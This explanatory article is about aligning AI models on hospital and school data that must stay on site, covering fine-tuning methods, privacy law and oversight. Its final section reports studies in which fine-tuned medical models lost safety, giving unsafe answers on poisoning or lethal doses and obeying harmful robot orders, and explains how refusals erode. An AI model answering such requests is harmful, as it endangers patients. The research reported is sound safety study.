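# Aligning AI models in hospitals and schools when the data cannot leave the institution

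## What does it mean to align a model when the data must stay inside the institution?

Aligning an AI model means getting it to behave as the people responsible for it intend. With large language models, the systems behind chatbots, the provider does most of this work. The provider is the company or laboratory that made the model, and its staff can read the data they train on. Hospitals and schools want a model that behaves well on their own cases. The best guide to that behavior is in patients' charts and messages or in pupils' work, which privacy law mostly keeps on site. So the institution (the hospital, school or district that holds the records) needs a way to teach the model without sending them out. An outside overseer, who may be the provider, an auditor or a regulator, also has to judge the result and vouch for the model without reading the data it learned from.

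Late in 2026, Monument Health, a healthcare organization in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked access to OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature and answers clinicians' questions. The organization had discovered that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records into the tool, according to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026). The chief information officer then faced objections to the block.

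Other institutions have had the same problem. In *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, MaineHealth warns its staff that it has no agreement with the vendor covering protected health information (PHI), and that the agreement an individual user can accept does not cover MaineHealth's data. Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to a tool it had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). Blocking AI tools may not help much either. *Israel blocks hospital AI tools* (Hadar, 2026) reports that, according to physicians and AI experts, use moved to personal devices when Israel's Health Ministry restricted AI in hospitals.

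OpenEvidence announced on December 3 that any US health system can now connect the tool to its electronic health records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The offer includes privacy agreements with the institution itself, according to *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System* (Pennic, 2026). These agreements settle who may handle the data, but not whether the tool behaves well on Monument's patients or who could check.

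### A message assistant and a homework tutor

Two invented cases make those questions concrete. In the first, three hospitals want to share one assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages, because answering them takes up so much of doctors' time. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* puts a primary care physician's load at about 150 inbox messages and an hour and a half a day. The largest hospital, a city teaching hospital, has 100,000 past messages with replies. A community hospital has 20,000. The smallest has 2,000 and is in farming country, so its patients sometimes write about pesticide exposure, which the other two almost never see.

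Suppose a patient asks for a refill and mentions in passing that one arm has gone numb. The assistant should draft a reply sending the patient to urgent care and flag the message for a nurse. The refill can wait. If the chart does not settle a question, the assistant should say so in the draft or ask for the missing information. The assistant only writes drafts, and the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends that a clinician edit each one before it goes out, paying particular attention to urgency and warning symptoms. It also recommends a clear escalation route for patient messages.

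The other case is a school district that wants a homework tutor. The tutor should find the step where the pupil went wrong and ask about it. If it gives away the answer, it has failed, even if the answer is right. If a pupil types in the middle of her homework that she would rather not be alive, the tutor has to alert an adult at the school quickly.

A good general model already does some of this, but it cannot supply local details, such as the rule that messages after six o'clock go to the triage nurse, the name of the counselor on duty, or the district's method for teaching long division.

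### How training changes a model's behavior

A language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for each possible next piece of text. The provider sets the weights by training the model on an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning means training the finished model further on a smaller, specialized dataset.

The simplest kind is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The institution supplies prompts with replies it considers good, and the model learns to imitate those replies as training raises their probability. The data include no examples of bad replies and don't show which parts of a good reply mattered.

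Preference data fill that gap. They are pairs of answers to one prompt, marked to show which is better: two drafts to the patient with the numb arm, say, and a nurse's choice between them. The older way to use them is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which starts from an SFT model and then trains a second model, the reward model, to score answers. A common assumption links the scores to people's choices. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ with rewards $r$,

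$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Finally the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes toward high scores minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it has seen.

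Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to leave the reward model out. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the last step of RLHF has an exact solution. The best model takes each answer's probability under the starting model, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that everything sums to one; $\beta$ sets the strength of the drift penalty. Solving that equation for $r$ expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Compare two answers to the same prompt and that term cancels. What remains is a loss that preference pairs can train directly:

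$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is an answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs. Before training, the two copies agree, so both ratios equal 1 and the formula gives the nurse's choice a 50% chance of winning, for a loss of 0.69. Let $\beta$ be 0.5, and suppose training doubles the probability of the draft she preferred and halves that of the other. The chance rises to two in three and the loss falls to 0.41. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change the weights most. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two drafts, it can also fall while both become less likely.

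DPO's practical appeal for a hospital is that it needs the pairs and two copies of one model, but no scoring of fresh answers during training. Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, with DPO taking two to four times as long as SFT. One task used 1,800 messages from Stanford clinics. A physician had labeled each message as urgent or not, and as a job for a physician or a medical assistant. DPO used the wrong label as the rejected answer. At picking the right responder, Llama 3 8B scored 0.55 before fine-tuning, 0.58 after SFT and 0.74 after DPO, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Results were mixed for judging urgency, which is closer to spotting red flags. Llama scored 0.81 before fine-tuning, 0.79 after SFT and 0.91 after DPO, while a second model, Mistral 7B, started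 at 0.88 and ended at 0.85, a difference that could easily be chance. Both models are small, and old by late 2026, and the labels come from one doctor.

Changing every weight of a large model is expensive, so most institutions would train a LoRA adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to some of them. The original model multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W_0$, and the adapted model multiplies it by $W_0 + BA$ instead. $B$ is tall and thin, $A$ is short and wide, and only these two are trained. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing before training. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, one such $W_0$ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million numbers. If $B$ has four columns and $A$ has four rows, together they hold about 98,000. The file to be stored shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes,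 and quality matched or beat full fine-tuning on the models tested.

An adapter therefore holds everything the institution taught the model in a file small enough to send, and subtracting it restores the original model. Adapters are the natural thing for hospitals to exchange when they want to pool what they have learned, and for an overseer to request. But they are hard to interpret because they contain only numbers.

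All of this assumes that the institution has access to the model's weights. *On the Evolution of Federated Post-Training Large Language Models* (Guo, Wang et al., 2025) classifies methods for training on scattered private data by how much of the model is accessible: all of its internals, some of them, or only its inputs and outputs. In the last case, the institution can't compute how each weight should change, so it is mostly limited to working on the prompt.

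### What the records add

An institution's records contain local cases, like the pesticide messages. They also contain rare failures, such as a message that somebody marked routine two days before the patient came in by ambulance, or a tutoring chat that a teacher reported. A provider could invent cases like these but would have to guess at the details. The records also show what experts preferred, sometimes without extra labeling. When a clinician rewrites a draft before sending it, the draft and the final reply form a preference pair. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that nearly every draft in live pilots needed editing, so there would be plenty of these pairs.

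Still, what an institution did is not always what it would want a model to do. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, worked with 146,000 message-and-reply pairs from a US academic hospital and kept the real data on a secure server. They adapted three small models there, by SFT on 144,000 of the pairs and by a form of DPO. For the DPO version, automated agents built the preference pairs around eight themes that the researchers had worked out with doctors and nurses. A classifier then estimated how often replies touched on each theme:

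| Share of replies containing | Clinicians | Before fine-tuning | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 2% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 23% | 28% |
| A contingency plan | 22% | 18% | 2% | 25% |

A contingency plan is a line such as "call triage if you feel dizzy", much like the escalation the three hospitals want. Training on real replies nearly eliminated these lines, probably because the models reproduced the patterns in those replies. The clinicians' 22% is an average over three test sets. In two of them, paid experts wrote the replies with the themes in front of them, whereas clinicians wrote the training replies during ordinary working days. If so, SFT on a hospital's own records would teach its assistant to write the way clinicians do when they are busiest. The DPO models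 did better because somebody had first decided what a good reply contains.

That decision is contested. Some clinicians told Seegmiller and colleagues that a contingency plan burdens patients more than it helps them. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another saved only 24% of the editing. The best models saved 25 to 26%, so there may be little to gain from imitating clinicians in general. Three hospitals sharing one assistant would have to decide whose preferences it follows.

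### What an overseer can see

The institution can examine all of this itself, but an overseer can see only what the institution is allowed to show. Oversight consists of four powers: inspecting the data, following the training, testing the model's behavior and monitoring its use. The vanishing contingency plans are a good test case for them.

Anyone who could inspect the 144,000 training replies could have counted the contingency plans in them beforehand and predicted the problem. Tracking which data went in and when, and keeping intermediate versions of the model, would show when the model stopped including the plans and, if several hospitals contributed, whose replies were responsible.

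Testing a model doesn't require its training data, but it does require the model and realistic cases. Seegmiller and colleagues could release only their 100 partly artificial messages. The 600 real test cases stayed on the server, and they ran commercial models only on the public set. Savage and colleagues published all the models from their study except the ones trained on patient messages, so outsiders can download the model that answers exam questions but can't try the one that triages patients.

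Monitoring catches failures that nobody thought to test for, but the logs contain patients' words and need the same protection as the charts. Monitoring also doesn't always show whether a model's answers are right. For example, ICT&health cites a study in *JAMA* of 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians put to OpenEvidence, which established only what they asked about.

These powers can only partly replace one another. A test would have shown that the plans were missing but not why, and someone reading the data could have explained the gap without knowing how closely the model would follow the data. Workarounds such as federated learning, differential privacy, synthetic data, and written instructions with a few examples differ in which of the four powers they leave the overseer. Any choice among them has to take this into account, along with how well the finished model performs.

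The two invented cases also differ in who the outsider is. Each of the three hospitals is an outsider to the other two's records, so the teaching hospital may use an assistant that learned partly from messages its own staff can never read. The district has no partners, but it probably has no staff who have ever fine-tuned a model either. Its outsiders are the people who could check the tutor competently, and they are not allowed to see the pupils' chats.

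## What does privacy law forbid, and what does it allow?

Privacy law usually lets records leave a hospital or school under certain conditions, but staff tend to describe an unmet condition as a ban. For MaineHealth, the right agreement with OpenEvidence would remove the obstacle. In other cases, the obstacle is a clause in an existing contract or the institution's own caution. Federated learning and the other workarounds reduce quality or oversight, so a hospital should first find out whether it only needs a contract.

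### Patient records in the United States

The Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, forbids a hospital to use or disclose PHI unless the rule permits it or the patient authorizes it in writing. A hospital needs no authorization for treatment, payment, or "health care operations", which include quality improvement and customer service. The teaching hospital's own staff could plausibly fine-tune the message assistant on its 100,000 messages as part of these operations. But if the main aim is generalizable knowledge, the work is research, and the hospital usually needs each patient's authorization or a waiver from a review board.

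An outside company can do the same work as a business associate, HIPAA's term for a contractor that handles PHI on an institution's behalf. The company and the institution must first sign a business associate agreement (BAA), which sets out what the company may do with the data. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York bar journal, applies this rule to the developer of a virtual scribe, software that writes up patients' visits. The developer receives PHI to analyze it for the medical practice, so it needs a BAA and may receive only the minimum PHI necessary for that work.

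A vendor may therefore train on patient records when the training is a service to the hospital and the BAA allows it. Training a product for other customers is much harder to justify. With narrow exceptions, a business associate may use PHI only in ways the hospital itself could, and improving a product for sale elsewhere is not a hospital operation. One exception covers the business associate's "proper management and administration", but it probably doesn't cover product development. *Healthcare AI Deployment* (2026), from the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises against ever training general-purpose models on PHI. This advice is stricter than the rule, which would allow such training if every patient authorized it.

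HIPAA bars the sale of PHI without the patient's authorization, and Holland & Hart's *Use of PHI for Non-Patient Purposes* points out that the definition of a sale includes indirect payment. If a vendor offers a hospital cheaper software in return for its messages, the deal could count as a sale.

HIPAA might even let the three hospitals pool their 122,000 messages. If all three hire the same contractor, it may combine their records for what the rule calls "data aggregation." Morgan Lewis' *Feeding the Machine* (2026) stresses that this term is narrower than it sounds. The contractor must hold the records as a business associate of each hospital, and the combined analysis must relate to those hospitals' own operations. Lawyers could argue over whether training a shared assistant counts as such an analysis. Even if it does, the BAA or the privacy notice that patients received may forbid it,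 as Morgan Lewis also notes.

The hospitals could instead exchange a limited data set, a version of the records that leaves out names, phone numbers and other direct identifiers but can keep dates and towns. The recipient signs a data use agreement and may use the set for research, public health or health care operations. Anyone preparing the set from patients' messages still has to find and remove every name in the free text.

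Fully de-identified data fall outside HIPAA, and a vendor may train any product on them. If the vendor does the de-identifying itself, the BAA must allow that. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explains the two routes in HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012):

- Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 categories of identifiers, among them names, all dates more exact than the year, and most geographic detail below the level of a state. It must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.
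- Under Expert Determination, a qualified statistician documents that the risk of identification is "very small". HHS sets no number for this. The expert can keep details that Safe Harbor would remove, such as the date of an operation, if the overall risk stays low enough.

Patients' messages are hard to de-identify under Safe Harbor. HHS makes no exception for free text, so the hospital must remove listed identifiers wherever they appear. A message can also identify its writer without containing any of them. HHS gives the example of a record that lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university. In farming country, a message about a spill at the only large orchard could do the same. Unusual messages like these are the hardest to de-identify, and the other hospitals need them most.

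HIPAA allows more oversight than hospitals often assume. A hospital can hire an auditor as a business associate and show it the charts, because HIPAA counts quality assessment as a health care operation. The auditor could read the training replies and count the contingency plans. But it would work for the hospital it was judging, and it could publish only what it had de-identified.

### Pupils' records in the United States

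The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) covers schools that receive federal education money. A school generally needs a parent's written consent to disclose identifiable information from a pupil's education records. Contracts for classroom software usually rely on an exception to this rule for "school officials". An outside company qualifies if it does work the school's employees would otherwise do and the school directly controls how the company uses and keeps the records. The company may use the records only for the purpose for which the school shared them.

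The result for the district is roughly the same as for hospitals under HIPAA. A vendor may train the district's tutor on the district's chats, but it may not use those chats to train a tutor it sells elsewhere. An adapter suits this limit well because the vendor can keep one district's adapter separate from its other products and delete it when the contract ends. A vendor that merged adapters from twenty districts would have a weaker legal case, because each district would then be paying partly for a product that serves the others.

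A vendor may reuse de-identified records, but FERPA has no equivalent of HIPAA's list of 18 kinds of identifiers to remove. Someone has to reasonably determine that nobody could identify the pupil, even by combining several releases or using other available information. In a small school, a chat that mentions a parent's arrest could fail that test even with every name removed.

The school-official exception also allows an evaluator hired by the district to read the chats, provided the evaluator works under the district's direct control and uses them only to check the tutor. The exception doesn't allow the district to share the chats with anyone else who asks, such as a university group that wants to compare tutors across the country. FERPA has another exception for studies that schools commission to improve instruction, but it requires a written agreement and that the data be destroyed afterward.

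The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) also protects pupils under 13, by requiring companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from them online. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has long let schools consent in parents' place, but only when the company uses the information for the school's educational purposes and for no other commercial purpose. The FTC proposed adding this practice to the COPPA rule but left it out of the final amendments, so it still rests on guidance.

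Since April 22, 2026, those amendments have required companies to get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's information to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its explanation of the rule, the FTC wrote that disclosures to train or develop AI are not integral. Companies also may not keep children's information indefinitely, and they need a written retention policy. Under these rules, the tutor's vendor may use a nine-year-old's chats to run and improve the service for the district. The school's permission alone does not allow the vendor to train its general product on those chats, and it needs separate parental consent to pass them to the base model's provider for training.

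### Health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects all personal data, and Article 9 also bans processing "special categories" of data, including health data, with ten exceptions. Three matter most to a hospital: the patient's explicit consent, the provision of health care or management of health services, and scientific research. The last two depend on EU or national law, so processing that is lawful in Finland may be unlawful in Germany. Consent is hard to obtain for old records, because the teaching hospital would have to write to every patient involved in its 100,000 messages.

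As in the United States, whether a vendor may train on the data depends on whose purposes the training serves. A vendor that fine-tunes the assistant as the hospital instructs is a processor and relies on the hospital's legal grounds. If it uses the data to train its own product, it becomes a controller, the party that decides why and how to use the data. It then needs its own lawful basis and Article 9 exception.

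Article 9's ban can also apply to records of schoolwork. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, cites a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on mixed data. If an organization collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban covers the whole set unless an exception applies. A single message from a pupil who says they don't want to be alive could therefore bring a year of tutoring chats under Article 9, even if most of the chats are about fractions.

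Hospitals often pseudonymize records by replacing names with codes and keeping the key to themselves. For years, European regulators treated pseudonymized data as personal data no matter who held it. The Court of Justice took a different view in *EDPS v SRB*, decided in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors and given them to the accounting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names. The Court held that the comments remained personal data for the SRB, which had the key, but were personal data for Deloitte only if it had means reasonably likely to identify the writers. Even so, the SRB should have assessed its duty to tell people about the recipient from its own position when it collected the comments, not from Deloitte's.

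Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) describes this as a move toward a contextual concept of personal data. The ruling gives hospitals only limited help. Coded messages might not be personal data for a vendor that cannot trace them, but the hospital that sends them still handles health data and still needs an exception to do so. The vendor must also be unable to identify people, which is doubtful when the message describes the orchard.

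The European Health Data Space, Regulation 2025/327, will create a new way to get access to patient data. From March 26, 2029, hospitals will have to make most types of electronic health data available for secondary use, meaning uses other than the patient's own care. Some types, such as genetic data, will be added on March 26, 2031. Patients may opt out of secondary use. A company or researcher applies to a national health data access body for a permit, and the permitted purposes include training, testing and evaluating algorithms. The permit holder works in a secure processing environment and may download only non-personal data, such as anonymized statistics, and only after the access body has reviewed it.

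Here it is nearly true that the data cannot leave, although they are confined to the environment rather than to the hospital. A vendor could gain access to records that a hospital would never have chosen to share, and train a model on them. It would then have to persuade the access body that the model contains no personal data.

### Are trained weights personal data?

Whether an adapter's weights are personal data also determines what three European hospitals could exchange. If the weights are not personal data, the hospitals can share the adapter even though they cannot share patient charts.

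According to the EDPB, whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous depends on the model. Information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and come out again, even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A regulator should accept that a model is anonymous only if the evidence shows an insignificant likelihood both that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training set and that its answers to queries would relate to those people. This assessment must consider every means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model built to reveal such data, such as one fine-tuned to mimic a particular person's voice, cannot count as anonymous.

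Researchers have extracted training text from some language models, so the community hospital could not assume that an adapter trained on its 20,000 messages would pass the test for anonymity. The hospital would have to run attacks on the adapter and document the results. If the adapter fails, it is health data, and sending it to the other hospitals requires the same legal grounds as sending the messages. The same reasoning applies to the updates that hospitals exchange in federated learning, which are not anonymous merely because the charts stay on site.

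Who receives the adapter may also matter. The logic of *EDPS v SRB*, decided nine months after the EDPB's opinion, suggests that an adapter shared with two hospitals under contract faces fewer realistic attacks than one posted online. A hospital that relied on this inference would be taking a risk.

If an organization deploys a model that was trained elsewhere and still contains personal data, the EDPB expects regulators to ask whether that organization checked that the training was lawful. The teaching hospital would have to ask its partners where their messages came from. If the weights are anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, even if the training broke the law. Regulators can still act against the original violation and, in some cases, order the model deleted.

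American law has no comparable test. In its January 2025 explanation of a proposed security rule, HHS treated electronic PHI in AI training data and prediction models as protected by HIPAA, but it did not say how to tell whether a particular set of weights contains PHI. A hospital that wants to release an adapter can ask a statistician for an expert determination, though HHS wrote its guidance on that method for records rather than model weights. The FTC's 2023 order against Edmodo, an education platform, required the company to delete any models or algorithms it had built with children's data collected without proper consent.

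Anonymity also helps an overseer, because the institution can share a model that passes the EDPB's test, including its weights, with outside testers. To claim anonymity, the institution has to give regulators documentation of how it limited and protected the training data. That documentation covers leaks, so it could be flawless even if the assistant has a fault in its behavior, such as never writing a contingency plan.

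### What Europe is about to change

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening several of these rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of its changes to the GDPR is law yet.

Under the first change, information would not be personal data for an organization that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Commission said this followed from *EDPS v SRB*, but the Court had also said that data can indirectly become personal for an organization that passes them to someone able to identify people. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in their Joint Opinion 2/2026 that the proposal went beyond the Court's rulings. Their summary, the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus*, urges lawmakers not to adopt it. They also opposed letting the Commission decide by itself when pseudonymized data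 stop being personal. They seem to be right that the proposal goes beyond the rulings, since it leaves out the part of the ruling that would bind a hospital passing coded records down a chain of vendors.

The other two changes concern AI training. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a new Article 88c would confirm that developers may rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that end up in AI training sets. The authorities thought Article 88c unnecessary because the GDPR already allows this basis in some cases. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says they support the Article 9 exception for incidental and residual data, but not for data at the core of the AI system.

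In April 2026 the member states rejected Article 88c, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. On October 21 they agreed on a negotiating position that brings it back as Article 88bis (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymization. It would also allow sensitive data in AI training under new safeguards. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027 and cannot negotiate a final text with the Council until it does.

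noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement from a privacy campaign group, calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation" and argues that it adds no real safeguards. The right to object, which the Council mentions, would apply anyway. Rudl too calls the legal basis shaky. The criticism is aimed at large technology companies that hold decades of chats and posts, and for them the change could be large.

Hospitals and schools would gain less. Legitimate interests can be a legal basis for using ordinary personal data, but health data also need an Article 9 exception. Under the GDPR, public authorities cannot use this basis when performing their tasks, which would rule it out for many public hospitals and state schools. A message assistant learns from patients' messages, so they are not incidental, and on the data protection authorities' reading the new exception would not cover them. The data protection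 authorities also supported a common definition of scientific research, which could matter more to a university hospital than either AI provision because research already has an exception.

A separate law with a similar name, the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the EU's AI Act and has been in force since July 2026. From the start, the Council of the EU told delegations to discuss the GDPR changes separately. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval in June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval later that month.

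The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They had to restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete them once they had corrected the bias. The amendment extends this permission to more systems and organizations through a new Article 4a, which Abreu Advogados' *Opinion on the Proposed Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* describes as proposed. According to Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*, the extension was a central concern for the EDPB and the EDPS. A hospital could use the provision to check whether its assistant misses warning symptoms more often in messages from one ethnic group, but the provision does not generally permit training on patient charts.

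The rules favor different workarounds, and some of them favor none:

| Rule | What it blocks | What it permits | Workaround it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | A vendor using PHI for its own products without authorization | Training for the hospital under a BAA, perhaps on pooled records; any use of de-identified data | Often none beyond a contract; otherwise synthetic data that an expert has certified |
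| FERPA | Reuse of pupils' records beyond the school's purpose | Training for that school under its direct control; reuse of de-identified records | An adapter for one district, or written instructions with invented examples |
| COPPA | Training a general product on the school's consent alone; passing data on for AI training without separate parental consent | Running and improving the service for the school | Written instructions with invented examples |
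| GDPR, Article 9 | Using health data without an exception | Care, research or explicit consent, partly under national law | Federated fine-tuning, with differential privacy to support a claim that the updates are anonymous |
| European Health Data Space, from 2029 | Downloading personal data from the secure environment | Training and testing AI inside it with a permit | Differentially private training or synthetic data, if the output proves anonymous |
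| AI Act, Article 4a | Using the bias exception for general training | Finding and correcting bias with sensitive data | None; it supports testing on site |

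## What happens to a model's safety when an institution fine-tunes it on its own data?

A provider tests a model for safety before releasing it, but the results hold only for the weights it tested. When the teaching hospital fine-tunes that model on its 100,000 messages, the weights change, and the new model may answer requests that the original refused. This safety regression can happen even if every training message is lawful, accurate and kind. An overseer who has studied the base model closely but has never seen the messages can't assume that the fine-tuned model is equally safe.

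### How much safety medical models lose

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with Japanese conversations that open with an innocent question and work toward a harmful one over three turns. Each conversation targets one of 67 ethical guidelines of the Japan Medical Association. Two other language models scored every answer from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). Over 2,345 conversations, Qwen3-8B averaged 5.60, and its medical fine-tune, II-Medical-8B, averaged 4.50. In the same comparison at 32 billion weights, the average fell from 6.40 to 4.85, so the larger model started out safer but lost more. Few patients deliberately try to trap an assistant this way, but a patient who keeps rephrasing a request for more painkillers puts similar pressure on it.

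Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked models single questions instead in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*. Their benchmark, MedHarm, has 1,100 questions on matters such as covert poisoning and lethal doses, many of them phrased as clinical or forensic work. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. UltraMedical, which Li and colleagues list as a fine-tune of that model, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and most of those answers contained instructions concrete enough to act on. Another medical fine-tune of the same model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%. Both were fine-tuned for medicine, so the difference must come from the particular training data and method, which an outsider can't see when the data stay on site.

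UltraMedical's 61.2% is close to the 59.7% of the raw Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse anything. Either the medical training erased nearly all of Meta's safety work, or UltraMedical's developers started from the raw model and the comparison uses the wrong baseline. The baseline also matters for Aloe, another medical model. Li and colleagues call Aloe the one case in which fine-tuning improved safety, because its rate of 23.9% is far below the raw model's. But a hospital would be choosing between Aloe and the Instruct version, whose rate is 1.6%.

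Fine-tuning a model on medical exam questions can weaken its safety. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) used an ordinary LoRA adapter to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams. Afterward, between 33% and 38% of general harmful requests from three benchmarks succeeded. The rate before training was probably near 7%, the starting rate in a separate run on the same model. Training on general instructions left attack success at 35% to 40%, so the medical content is not the cause.

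All these models are small, and minor changes to the test can greatly change a fine-tuned model's safety score. The direction of the results is more reliable than their magnitude.

### A conflict over UltraMedical

Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated robot in a patient's room and gave each one 270 harmful orders, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. A judge model decided whether each response violated the American Medical Association's principles of ethics. Across 14 pairs of medical models and their general counterparts, medical training made no significant difference to how often models violated the principles, and seven of the medical models did better than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models committed fewer violations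 than their counterparts, while Aloe, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 committed more.

The two studies probably share a checkpoint. Li and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter UltraMedical built on Llama 3.1, and Nakao and Takemoto tested versions built on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. But MedHarm tests whether a model will write down dangerous medical knowledge, while the robot study tests whether it will carry out a plainly wrong order by issuing commands in a fixed format. Safety training on ordinary conversation may carry over poorly to that format.

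The starting points also differ. In the robot study, all 17 Llama-family models, which seem to include the medical versions, broke the principles in more than 60% of cases. UltraMedical had plenty of room to improve there and still ended up unsafe, whereas in MedHarm its parent was already at 1.6%, which left little room for improvement. Fine-tuning may also have made UltraMedical worse at writing robot commands, which would reduce the harm it did without making it more cautious. Nakao and Takemoto checked whether models carried out harmless orders, but their main measure counted only explicit refusals, so it could miss a model that didn't refuse but wrote faulty commands.

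Both results can therefore be right. MedHarm is the closer test for an assistant that writes text. The two studies' results for Aloe agree when MedHarm's comparison is with the Instruct version.

### Why harmless records can weaken refusals

One explanation is that refusal depends on the first few tokens of an answer, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. After an opening like "I cannot", the rest of the refusal follows naturally, so a small shift in the probability of those opening tokens can be enough to turn a refusal into an answer.

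Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". To see how a model learns such a phrase, they trained one model to answer harmful requests with a fixed refusal and another to answer them with a fixed, unrelated sentence. Both models learned their sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. A model seems to learn a stock refusal with little connection to what the request says, and further training can overwrite the refusal as easily as the model learned it.

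Fine-tuning on hospital messages would probably do this quickly. Clinicians' replies tend to open with a greeting and then help, so nearly all of the 100,000 examples would teach the model to begin helpfully. Pupils' chats about fractions would have the same effect.

Providers could train models to explain what is wrong with each particular request they refuse, but this made refusals only slightly more durable when Zhang and colleagues tested it on Mistral-7B. After safety training, 11% of the model's answers to harmful requests were harmful. This rose to 70% after further training on harmless data, compared with 73% to 87% for other styles of refusal.

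Another explanation is a kind of forgetting. As a model reads a request, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, and in a safety-trained model a few directions in the space of activations largely control refusal. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri tracked these directions through 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. The match between the activations for harmful requests and the original refusal directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63, while the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. They argue that this is more specific than general forgetting, because the updates for the new task push along the same directions that control refusal. Holding those directions steady prevented most of the loss of safety, which is stronger evidence of a cause than the two trends moving together.

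If either explanation is right, an overseer could read every record and find nothing wrong. Sometimes, though, the answers themselves break safety rules. HealthCareMagic-100k, the public dataset most like the three hospitals' messages, contains about 100,000 real exchanges between patients and doctors on a consultation website. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol rate each answer for risk to patients, and it rated only 27.68% as relatively safe.

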